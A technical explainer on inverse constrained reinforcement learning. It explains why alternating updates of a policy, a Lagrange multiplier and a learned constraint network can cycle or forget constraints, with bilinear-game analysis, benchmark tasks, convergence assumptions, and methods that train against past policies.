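# Training instability when constraint networks and policies are learned in alternation

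## What is trained when a constraint network and a policy are updated in turn?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the rules an expert obeyed, given the expert's goal and recordings of the expert's behavior. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap to the next car is hard to write as a formula because it depends on speed, traffic and weather.

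Most ICRL methods alternate between training a policy network, which picks actions, and a constraint network, which gives each situation and action a cost, usually between 0 (allowed) and 1 (forbidden). The policy trains under the current costs, then the constraint network trains to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Each network's target shifts whenever the other one changes. A run can therefore oscillate or lose a constraint it had already found, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can reach different results.

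### Reward, cost and budget

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a generic model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h so that it covers every car. The driver wants to arrive quickly, but the road has a speed limit of 100 km/h that the model doesn't include.

The standard way to write such a task down is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$ (here position and speed), a set of actions $a$ (accelerate, brake), and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$, which here is higher the sooner the car arrives. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and running it produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the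 highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\alpha$. The policy must maximize $J(\pi)$ while keeping its expected total cost at or below $\alpha$. In the car example, $c$ is 1 above 100 km/h and 0 otherwise. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, so the car may never exceed the limit. If the budget is positive, the constraint is soft, and some trips may break the limit as long as the average cost per trip stays within budget. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) uses soft constraints, partly because the probability of a violation rarely reaches zero in an environment with any randomness.

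ICRL solves the inverse of this problem. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner the expert's trajectories, the budget, and the MDP with its reward but without its cost. The learner must recover a cost function under which the best policy would behave as the expert did.

Assuming that the reward is known helps separate constraints from preferences. A driver who holds 100 km/h may be obeying a limit or may just dislike speed, and the recordings alone can't settle which. With the reward fixed, the evidence for a constraint is the gap between the behavior that would have earned the most reward and what the expert did. The assumption is a limitation, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) counts it among the restrictive assumptions of existing work. Some ambiguity also remains when the reward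 is fixed. A constraint that forbids every state the expert never visited explains the data perfectly but is useless, so ICRL methods usually add some preference for forbidding as little as possible.

### The policy update

Hold the constraint network fixed for a moment. What remains is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, and the usual approach is to put a price on cost. Anwar and colleagues solve

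$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[c_\theta(\tau)]-\alpha\big).$$

The learned cost of a trajectory is $c_\theta(\tau)$, where $\theta$ is the constraint network's weights. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's behaviour is, and $1/\beta$ sets how much that randomness counts. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. Training updates the policy to increase this expression and $\lambda$ to decrease it. When expected cost is over budget, the bracket is positive, so decreasing the expression means raising $\lambda$, and cost counts more in the next policy step. When the policy is under budget, $\lambda$ falls back towards zero. The policy steps use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each update small.

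Anwar and colleagues write that they set the budget to a very small value, and warn that no policy would satisfy the constraint if it were exactly zero, since the network's output never quite reaches its limit. However, their table of settings lists the budget as 0.0. This may be rounding, but if the budget is exactly zero, the bracket is always positive and $\lambda$ can only increase. The table also lists the entropy weight as 0.0, which matters for the other half of the method.

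### The constraint update

The constraint update starts from a model of the expert. Scobee and Sastry borrow the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and add that forbidden trajectories have probability zero:

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids the constraint set $C$ and 0 otherwise. $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to one. $\beta$ is the same as before; a large value means the expert hardly ever picks a worse trajectory.

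The best constraint makes the demonstrations most probable. Their rewards are fixed, so the only way to raise their probability is to shrink $Z_C$ by forbidding high-reward trajectories that the expert never took. For example, forbidding driving at 300 km/h shrinks $Z_C$ a lot, while forbidding 5 km/h barely changes it because a driver in a hurry was unlikely to go that slowly anyway.

On a small discrete problem, Scobee and Sastry can add constraints one at a time and pick the most helpful each time. With continuous states there is no list to pick from. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the indicator with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. The cost is simply $1-\zeta_\theta$. A trajectory's permission score is the product of the scores of its steps, and the gradient of the average log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$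 comes out as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[g_\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[g_\theta(\tau)],\qquad g_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

Here $g_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the permission score of trajectory $\tau$ fastest. The first term averages $g_\theta(\tau)$ over the expert's trajectories, so following it raises permission wherever the expert went. The subtracted term averages $g_\theta(\tau)$ over trajectories of $\pi_\theta$, the optimal policy under the current constraint network, and lowers permission wherever that policy goes. The terms cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike.

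ICRL needs a policy in its training loop to estimate the agent term. This term comes from differentiating $\log Z_C$, where $Z_C$ is a sum over every possible trajectory and cannot be computed for a robot. The derivative equals an average over the trajectories that the constrained maximum-entropy policy would produce, so samples from a trained policy can be used to estimate it. This works exactly only if the policy is the maximum-entropy policy and has been trained to convergence under the current $\theta$. The experiments set the entropy weight to zero, which makes the agent a plain reward maximizer, so its samples only approximate those the derivation requires.

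Multiplying the step scores also makes the trajectory cost very strict. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) defines this cost as one minus the product of the step scores. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.999, the product is about 0.37 and the trajectory's cost is about 0.63, although no single step looks like a violation.

### One full round

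Put together, a round of ICRL goes like this:

1. Train the policy on the Lagrangian objective, using the current constraint network for the cost.
2. Run the policy and record a batch of trajectories.
3. Take several gradient steps on the constraint network, with the expert's trajectories in the expert term and the new batch in the agent term.
4. Go back to step 1, until the policy's behaviour matches the expert's or the rounds run out.

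Anwar and colleagues allow up to ten gradient steps per round in step 3. They use importance weights to correct for outdated samples, and they stop early if the network has changed too much.

In the car example, the first policy is trained against an untrained constraint network and might drive at 300 km/h, while the expert's records contain nothing above 100. The constraint update raises the cost of speeds that only the agent visited. Below 100, where both have driven, the agent and expert terms oppose each other. In the next round, 300 has a high cost, so the policy shifts to a fast speed whose cost is still low. That could be 150, which the network has few samples of because the agent passed through it only briefly while accelerating. The next constraint update then raises the cost of 150 too. If all goes well, the policy ends just under 100, where the agent's behavior matches the expert's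 and the updates no longer change the network. Only speeds that the current policy reaches contribute to the agent term, so speeds that only earlier policies reached no longer count.

The amount of training in a round can vary widely. For their robot experiments, Gaurav and colleagues list 125 rounds of 10,000 simulator steps each for their runs of the Anwar method, and five rounds of 200,000 steps each for their own method, which trains a new policy each round. The longer rounds come much closer to producing the fully trained policy that the theory assumes, but they leave only five chances to correct the constraint.

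### Which problem sits inside which

Training updates the policy, the multiplier and the constraint network, each with its own learning rate. On the Half-Cheetah robot, Anwar and colleagues use 0.0003 for the policy, 0.1 for the multiplier and 0.01 for the constraint network. On the Ant robot, they cut the policy's rate to a tenth and raise the multiplier's tenfold. The three rates aren't directly comparable because each multiplies a different kind of gradient, but the balance between them clearly had to be set by hand for each robot.

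The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the whole thing as one objective. Leaving out the entropy terms, it is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r-\lambda c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\lambda c]-\lambda\alpha.$$

The innermost loop trains the policy to maximize reward minus the cost times a multiplier, with the cost function and multiplier held fixed. The middle loop adjusts the multiplier until the policy meets the budget. The outermost loop trains the cost function, raising the cost where the agent goes and the expert doesn't. Strictly, each inner problem should be solved before the one around it is updated, but in practice each gets only a few updates before training moves on.

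Papers that count all of these layers call the problem tri-level. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this structure inherently complex because the variables depend on one another. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about a simpler alternative, says the extra level comes from solving a constrained problem inside an algorithm that already alternates. It adds that the result may be harder to solve than learning a reward from scratch, which would remove much of the reason for assuming a known reward.

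Other papers describe the problem as bi-level because they treat constrained reinforcement learning, including its multiplier, as a single step, which leaves only the policy and the constraint. These papers order the two levels differently. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues call the policy objective the upper level and the constraint objective the lower one, while *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) puts the constraint in the outer level, as a classifier trained to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The second description fits the gradient better, since the constraint update needs a solved policy as input.

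*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still describes ICRL as typically relying on repeated exploration with constrained reinforcement learning as a subroutine, and presents its own method as a way to avoid this.

### The robot tasks and the expert data

Most of the evidence on stability comes from a few simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Anwar and colleagues used Half-Cheetah and Ant with a wall at a horizontal position of −3, and the benchmark by Liu and colleagues extended the idea to five tasks:

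| Task | Robot | Allowed positions | Steps per episode | State / action dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | two legs | x ≥ −3 | 1,000 | 18 / 6 |
| Blocked Ant | four legs | x ≥ −3 | 500 | 113 / 8 |
| Blocked Walker | two legs | x ≥ −3 | 500 | 18 / 6 |
| Blocked Swimmer | three segments | x ≤ 0.5 | 500 | 10 / 2 |
| Biased Pendulum | cart with a pole | x ≥ −0.015 | 100 | 4 / 1 |

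In the locomotion environments, the wall is in the direction the robot moves more easily, which is backwards for Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker and forwards for Swimmer. The reward is for distance covered, so a policy trained without the constraint runs straight through the wall. Obeying the constraint means learning to move in the harder direction, which is a large change of behaviour in the middle of training. On the Pendulum, the reward per step rises from 0.1 at the centre to 1 at −0.01, and the forbidden region starts at −0.015, so the cart can collect the full reward without violating the constraint only in a strip 0.005 wide.

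These constraints are simple, each a threshold on one coordinate, and the benchmark paper presents them as a stepping stone. Zhang and colleagues still use them, testing on Blocked Ant and a Half-Cheetah with an obstacle. Tasks with the same robot name can differ, though. Gaurav and colleagues moved the wall for Ant and Half-Cheetah from −3 to −1 to make the problem harder.

The expert in the robot tasks is a trained agent, not a human. For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues give a PPO agent the true constraint, as a cost of 1 for each violation, and train it with a Lagrange multiplier. They then collect trajectories from the trained agent, discarding any that violate the constraint, until they have enough. The resulting data are safe but not guaranteed to be optimal, although the likelihood above assumes an expert who is at least near-optimal. Gaurav and colleagues use a looser check, suited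 to soft constraints, which requires the average cost across the expert dataset to stay within budget.

### The benchmark's four methods

MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) is the benchmark's implementation of the Anwar method, the loop described above. BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) keeps the loop and the multiplier but trains the constraint network as a plain classifier between expert and agent trajectories, without the maximum-entropy derivation. VICRL (variational ICRL) learns a probability distribution over each permission score instead of a single number, to represent the uncertainty that comes from a limited set of demonstrations.

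GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) adapts the imitation learning method GAIL and has no multiplier. It adds the log of the learned safety score to the reward, so the policy maximizes $r+\log\zeta$ and a state-action pair with a score near zero incurs a very large penalty. Because GACL trains only the policy and the constraint network, comparing against it can help test whether the multiplier is causing instability. Other papers call GACL "GAIL-Constraint" and often call the Anwar method "ICRL".

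### How papers score a run

The benchmark measures feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before it first violates the true constraint, and violation rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Neither is very informative alone, because a robot can avoid all violations by standing still, or collect a fair amount of reward before running through the wall.

Violation figures from different papers often can't be compared directly. Anwar and colleagues report average violations per time step, while Zhang and colleagues count violating steps in a 1,000-step episode. If a robot touches the forbidden region for one step in every 1,000-step episode, its violation figure is 100% by the benchmark's definition, 0.001 by the Anwar measure and 1 by the Zhang count.

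To score the constraint itself, Gaurav and colleagues use constraint mean squared error (CMSE), called constraint error from here on. They lay an even grid over the relevant states and actions, compare the learned cost with the true cost at each point, and average the squared differences. For Ant and Half-Cheetah the grid is just the robot's position from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, and position is also the constraint network's only input. That makes the score easy to calibrate. With the wall at −1, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere scores 0.25, and one that forbids nothing scores about 0.40. (Their run of the Anwar method on Ant scored 0.41 with no visible spread over five seeds, suspiciously close to a constraint that forbids nothing.)

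Their other measure, normalized accrual dissimilarity (NAD), compares behaviour. It is the Wasserstein distance between how often the agent and the expert visit each grid point, with each set of counts scaled to sum to one. This distance is roughly the least work needed to shift one pile of visits into the shape of the other. Only the counts are normalized, so scores can exceed 10. A good NAD doesn't imply a good constraint. On Half-Cheetah, the Anwar method had a better average NAD than the method of Gaurav and colleagues (7.50 against 10.16), but its constraint error was seven times as large.

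## Why can alternating updates circle instead of settling?

Two learners that each improve against the other's latest move can still circle, even when each controls only one number. Suppose one learner changes $x$ to make $f(x,y)=xy$ smaller, and the other changes $y$ to make it larger. The solution is $(0,0)$, the only point from which neither can gain by moving. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive this game by simplifying a setup in which one network generates fake images and a second learns to detect them. The game has no noise and its gradients are exact, so any failure to settle comes from the updates themselves.

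### The spiral and the orbit

The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. If both learners step at the same time with step size $h$, the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x_t-hy_t)^2+(y_t+hx_t)^2=(1+h^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at every step, from any starting point. At $h=0.1$ that is half a percent per step, or about 1.64-fold after 100 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, give the geometric reason. The joint step runs along the tangent of a circle around the solution, so it always ends slightly outside that circle. A smaller $h$ slows the spiral but never turns it inwards.

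ICRL takes turns, which is a little different. Let $x$ move first and $y$ respond to the new $x$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-hy_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_{t+1}.$$

The first step changes $x^2$ by $-hy_t(x_{t+1}+x_t)$, and the second changes $y^2$ by $hx_{t+1}(y_{t+1}+y_t)$. Adding the two changes and rearranging gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2-hx_{t+1}y_{t+1}=x_t^2+y_t^2-hx_ty_t.$$

This quantity never changes, so every point of the run lies on the same curve, which is an ellipse for any $h$ below 2. At $h=0.1$ the ellipse is nearly a circle, so the distance from the solution stays within about 5% of its starting value. A lap takes about 63 steps.

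Bailey and colleagues prove a general version in which each learner has many variables and its own step size. If the step sizes are small enough, the pair stays at least some fixed distance from the solution, and from almost every start it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. Runs with different initial values therefore stay on different orbits instead of converging to the same solution, and where each one ends depends on when training stops.

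Real costs and multipliers have limits, which can shrink the circling without stopping it. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) ran alternating updates on rock-paper-scissors, where each player's choice is a set of probabilities that must stay between 0 and 1. The orbit lost energy each time it hit the boundary and shrank until it no longer touched it. After that, it circled inside the boundary with constant energy. In a game whose solution lies on the boundary, the run drifted towards the edge containing the solution but could still leave it again, even after many iterations.

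### The average converges, the last iterate doesn't

Although the alternating run never settles, its average does. Rearranging the $x$ update gives $y_t=(x_t-x_{t+1})/h$. When these are summed over $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{hT},\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t=\frac{y_T-y_0}{hT}.$$

On a bounded orbit, the numerators stay bounded while the denominators grow, so both averages approach zero at a rate of $1/T$. $x$ can only stay in a limited range if the updates it gets from $y$ cancel out over time. Simultaneous updates obey almost the same identity, but their numerators grow exponentially, so the average diverges too.

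The table gives the distance from the solution for a start at $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$. The last row uses extrapolation, a fix that Gidel and colleagues take from the older optimization literature. Each learner computes its gradient at the point a trial step would reach, then applies that gradient from its current point.

| Updates | Last iterate, 100 steps | Last iterate, 1,000 steps | Average, 100 steps | Average, 1,000 steps |
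|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Extrapolated | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Much of classical game theory concerns players' average behavior. A player's regret is how much better it would have done with the best single fixed choice. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret goes to zero, their average play approaches the solution. Bailey and colleagues show that a learner taking alternating gradient steps has bounded total regret however its opponent moves. Both learners on the ellipse are therefore no-regret players, meaning their average regret goes to zero, even though they circle forever.

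For a policy, the average means a policy mixture. The user stores the policy from every round and draws one at random for each episode. This can satisfy a constraint that none of its members satisfies sensibly. If the budget is 10 units of cost per trip, and half of the stored policies incur 0 and half incur 20, the mixture is exactly on budget, while every single trip is either overcautious or twice over the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that practitioners avoid the storage and the lottery by deploying the final policy, which gives up the guarantee. (Training against a policy mixture is a separate idea, and one of the proposed remedies for cycling in ICRL.)

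### Two such games inside ICRL

The first game is between the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. Let $e$ be the policy's excess cost, meaning its expected cost minus the budget. Near the solution, one more unit of cost earns about $\lambda^*$ more reward, where $\lambda^*$ is the price at which the policy has no reason to go over or under budget. The policy minimizes, and the multiplier maximizes,

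$$-J(\pi)+\lambda e\;\approx\;(\lambda-\lambda^*)\,e+\text{constant}.$$

This is the $xy$ game with $x=e$ and $y=\lambda-\lambda^*$. In the car example, suppose the penalty on speeding is too low. The car speeds up, and the excess cost pushes the penalty up. When the penalty reaches the right value, the excess cost is at its largest, so the penalty keeps rising. It peaks only when the car is back on budget, and by then it is high enough to push the car well below the limit. On a training plot, the curves for excess cost and penalty would be a quarter of a cycle apart.

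Alternating updates can oscillate even when the constraint isn't learned. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show the final policy oscillating on a problem with two actions and a known cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses neural networks and hand-written costs, reports pronounced oscillations for two standard Lagrangian methods in tests on eight tasks.

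The second game is between the policy and the constraint network. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set up constraint inference explicitly as a zero-sum game in which the constraint player tries to maximize the agent's cost relative to the expert's:

$$J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

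Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost, and $\rho$ is the expected number of visits to each state and action. Each term multiplies excess visits by cost.

Suppose the expert spends half its time in each of two lanes, and both lanes earn the same reward. Let $x$ be the agent's share of time in the left lane minus one half, and let $y$ be the cost of the left lane minus the cost of the right. The sum is then exactly $xy$. If the agent drifts left, the constraint update raises the left lane's cost and keeps raising it until the agent returns to an even split. The cost difference is largest at that point, so the agent overshoots to the right.

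The usual stopping rule ends training when the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. On this orbit, that happens at almost exactly the moment when the costs are most wrong. A run that stopped there would have a perfect policy but a constraint that penalizes a lane the expert used half the time. On Half-Cheetah, the Anwar method had a better behaviour score and a worse constraint, which is consistent with this, although a single comparison of averages can't identify the cause.

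Updates don't circle at states the expert never visits if the cost is stored separately for each state. The agent can't visit these states less often than the expert does, so their costs never fall. In the grid world that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, each shortcut stays forbidden once it has been ruled out, and eventually only the expert's route is left.

A constraint network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that lowers the penalty for driving in one lane can also lower the penalty for driving at 150 km/h. If the agent has stopped driving at 150, nothing in the current batch corrects the error. The next policy can return to that speed, and the network must then be trained to forbid it again. This seems the most direct way for a run to lose a constraint it had already learned.

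The two games also interfere with each other, because the policy responds only to the product $\lambda c$. If the constraint network doubles all its costs, the correct multiplier $\lambda$ halves. Each constraint update therefore moves the point that the multiplier and policy are circling.

### What real training adds

The toy learners know each other's exact position. In ICRL, the constraint update and the multiplier both need to know how the *best* policy under the current costs behaves, and they get a partly trained one. Lu and colleagues work out how much this matters when the cost is known. Let $\Phi_t$ measure the gap between the current policy and the best response to the current multiplier. With $K$ policy steps per multiplier step,

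$$\Phi_{t+1}\;\le\;\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\gamma^{K-1}\,(\Phi_t+D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is proportional to how far the multiplier has just moved. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=1$, the factor in front is 0.995, so the bound lets the gap build up to about 200 times $D_t$. With 100 policy steps it falls to about 0.6 times $D_t$. A single policy step per round can still be enough, but only if the multiplier moves very slowly. ICRL has a harder tracking problem, since each constraint update also moves the target, and it can do so in thousands of directions at once.

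In the $xy$ game, using samples that are one step old means that $y$ responds to $x_t$ instead of $x_{t+1}$. This makes alternating updates simultaneous and turns the bounded orbit into an outward spiral. An ICRL implementation that nominally alternates but trains the constraint network partly on the previous policy's trajectories lies somewhere in between, and the importance weights that Anwar and colleagues use correct for this only approximately. Sampling noise also tends to widen the orbit, because nothing on the ellipse pulls a run back towards the solution and random errors accumulate.

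Using neural networks adds further difficulties. Expected reward and cost are linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, which makes the problem tractable in theory. Liu and colleagues note that the constrained problem has no duality gap, meaning the best achievable value is the same whether one solves for the policy directly or through multipliers. But gradient steps change the policy's weights, and the objective isn't concave in the policy. Gidel and colleagues note that for non-convex losses, the kind of equilibrium training is meant to reach may not exist. Averaging is also harder, since the average of two networks' weights generally doesn't produce the average of their behaviour. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network with their averaged weights might steer into it.

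Finally, the constraint gradient vanishes where agent and expert data coincide. The payoff that Kim and colleagues give the constraint player is then zero for every constraint, so this part of the objective no longer keeps the network's parameters from drifting. With finite batches, the network trains on chance differences between two samples from the same distribution. If the policy network can't reproduce the expert, however, the gap between agent and expert data never closes, and the constraint update always has a difference to penalize. Gaurav and colleagues list a limited policy class and numerical trouble as reasons their own alternation may fail to converge or may stop too early.

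Some of these problems have partial fixes. A gradient penalty on the constraint network, for instance, can act as friction on the orbit.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Proofs about the average need an objective that is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing one, and they usually need choices to come from a compact (closed and bounded) set. Gidel and colleagues cite a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ for averaged gradient steps under such conditions. For alternating updates on games like $xy$ with bounded choices, Nan and colleagues prove a faster rate of $1/T$ whenever some solution lies strictly inside the boundary. They also ran alternating and simultaneous updates for a million iterations on random games with a fixed step size. The alternating average kept improving at about the predicted rate, while the simultaneous version failed to converge.

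Kim and colleagues prove the theorem closest to ICRL. They assume that the set of candidate constraints is convex and compact and contains the true one, that the constraint player has no regret, and that each round solves the constrained reinforcement learning problem. Under these conditions, at least one round produces a constraint whose policy earns as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint by no more than a margin that shrinks with training. The proof shows that the violation is small on average over rounds, so it must be small in some round. It doesn't identify that round, which need not be the last, and the algorithm picks one using validation data.

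Deep ICRL satisfies few of these assumptions. Costs between 0 and 1 are bounded, but the set of functions a network can represent is generally not convex, and a few PPO updates don't solve the inner problem. The no-regret condition is also doubtful. The constraint player in the theorem can satisfy this condition by fitting to data from all earlier policies, but the standard loop fits only to the latest batch. In the two-lane example, a constraint network trained fully on each new batch would always penalize the lane the agent had just left, and its regret would keep growing.

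Convergence of the last iterate requires more, and Lu and colleagues prove it for known costs by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. The entropy bonus helps because the best policy in a constrained MDP is often a random blend, for example of a fast route and a safe one. At the correct multiplier the two routes are equally good. If the multiplier is slightly too low, the best response is always the fast route, and if it is slightly too high, the best response is always the safe one, so even a perfect inner solver makes the policy jump back and forth. With an entropy weight $\tau$, the response changes gradually, and the theory allows multiplier steps up to about $\tau(1-\gamma)^3$ when there is one constraint. For $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ that is $10^{-8}$, a worst-case figure that nobody would use in practice. Anwar and colleagues' settings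 use an entropy weight of zero, for which the theory allows no positive step size.

The same proof requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. The upper bound on the multiplier is inversely proportional to the slack, the gap between that policy's cost and the budget. A hard constraint sets the budget to zero, and costs can't be negative, so no policy can be strictly below budget and the bound disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ICRL with a hard constraint, even without neural networks. A small positive budget might restore the condition, but the slack would then depend on the learned cost and change every round.

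Even when all the assumptions hold, convergence can be slow. With one policy step per multiplier step and a well-trained initial policy, Lu and colleagues' method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ gradient evaluations to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so halving the error takes about 11 times the work. Solving the inner problem accurately each time reduces this to about four times the work. These rates apply to policies stored as tables, and to policies built from fixed features if the features are expressive enough. Lu and colleagues leave general networks and large control tasks to future work.

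Other recent papers relax different assumptions. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers a learner that must explore an unknown environment. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies language models trained on human feedback under constraints. It finds that the last iterate of a standard method can fail to converge even if the policy's objective is strongly concave. To suppress the rotation, it adds a prediction of the next gradient, which is similar to extrapolation. All of these last-iterate results take the cost function as given, but in ICRL the cost function changes every round.

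## Does training against past policies stop the cycling?

Suppose an agent can choose among three routes, with rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The expert always takes C, so the hidden constraint rules out A and B. Suppose also that each constraint update uses only the latest policy's data and bans as few routes as possible while separating that data from the expert's. The agent first takes A, and the update bans A. The agent then takes B, and because the new data contains no A, the update bans only B. The agent goes back to A and never reaches C. If each update also uses the data from earlier rounds, the second update bans both A and B, and the agent takes C from the third round on.

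| Round | Latest data only: route taken | Banned afterwards | All data: route taken | Banned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A and B |
| 3 | A | A | C | A and B |
| 4 | B | B | C | A and B |

A real constraint network keeps its weights between rounds, so the ban on A would fade gradually as updates about B change the shared weights.

### Keeping every policy

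Gaurav and colleagues designed their method to keep the old policies. In its theoretical form, it starts with an empty set $\Pi$ and repeats two steps:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,c)\le\alpha,\qquad \Pi\leftarrow\Pi\cup\{\pi^*\},$$

$$c^*=\arg\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,c)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi_E,c)\le\alpha.$$

The first step is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, and it adds the resulting policy to the set $\Pi$. The second step raises the lowest cost among the stored policies as far as possible while keeping the expert within the budget $\alpha$. After two rounds of the route example, $\Pi$ contains A and B. The update maximizes the lower of their two costs, so it has to account for both routes and pushes both over budget.

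Their Theorem 1 is that this alternation converges, and that the last policy added produces the same trajectories as the expert. It has three assumptions:

- The reward is never negative.
- The number of possible policies is finite.
- No other policy earns exactly the expert's expected reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the loop has stopped on a policy that isn't the expert's. The expert was within budget in every round, so every stored policy earned at least as much as the expert, and by the third assumption strictly more. Take a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's total is exactly $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$, the three routes would cost 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. This cost puts every stored policy, including the last one, over budget, so the max-min update could have done the same. But the loop only stops if the last policy is within budget.

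The cost in that proof amounts to "don't earn more than the expert". It would satisfy the theorem perfectly well, and it contains no information about which roads are closed. The theorem is therefore about matching behaviour, and a run could fulfil it with a large constraint error. The argument also needs a positive budget, because with $\alpha=0$ the scaled cost is zero everywhere and rules nothing out. (The experiments do use positive budgets, for example 5 on Ant and 15 on Half-Cheetah.)

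Both assumptions weaken the theorem. Gaurav and colleagues argue that the first is harmless because one can add a constant to every reward without changing which policy is best. That holds if all episodes have the same length, but if reaching a goal ends the episode, adding the constant gives longer trips more total reward. They justify the second by pointing out that computers store numbers with finite precision. This does make the number of policies finite, but in the worst case the loop might have to go through all of them. Their policy networks have 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers alone, which at 32 bits each gives $2^{131072}$ settings, so the theorem provides no useful limit on the number of rounds.

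The third assumption excludes the two-lane example, where every split of time between the lanes earns the same reward as the expert's. Once $\Pi$ contains a left-lane policy and a right-lane policy, the max-min update gives both lanes the same cost, and the costs stop cycling. But equal costs don't favour the expert's even split over any other, so the loop can stop with the agent always in one lane.

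*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) restates the theorem but omits the third assumption, that a non-expert policy never earns the expert's reward. The theorem needs this assumption, and the omission seems accidental, because the text still refers to three assumptions but lists two, and the proof still relies on the third.

### Replacing the set with a weighted mixture

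The max-min update is hard to run. It combines a discrete choice among stored policies with a continuous search over network weights. In practice, Gaurav and colleagues maximize the average cost of a policy mixture instead,

$$c^*=\arg\max_c J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi_E,c)\le\alpha,$$

and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee.

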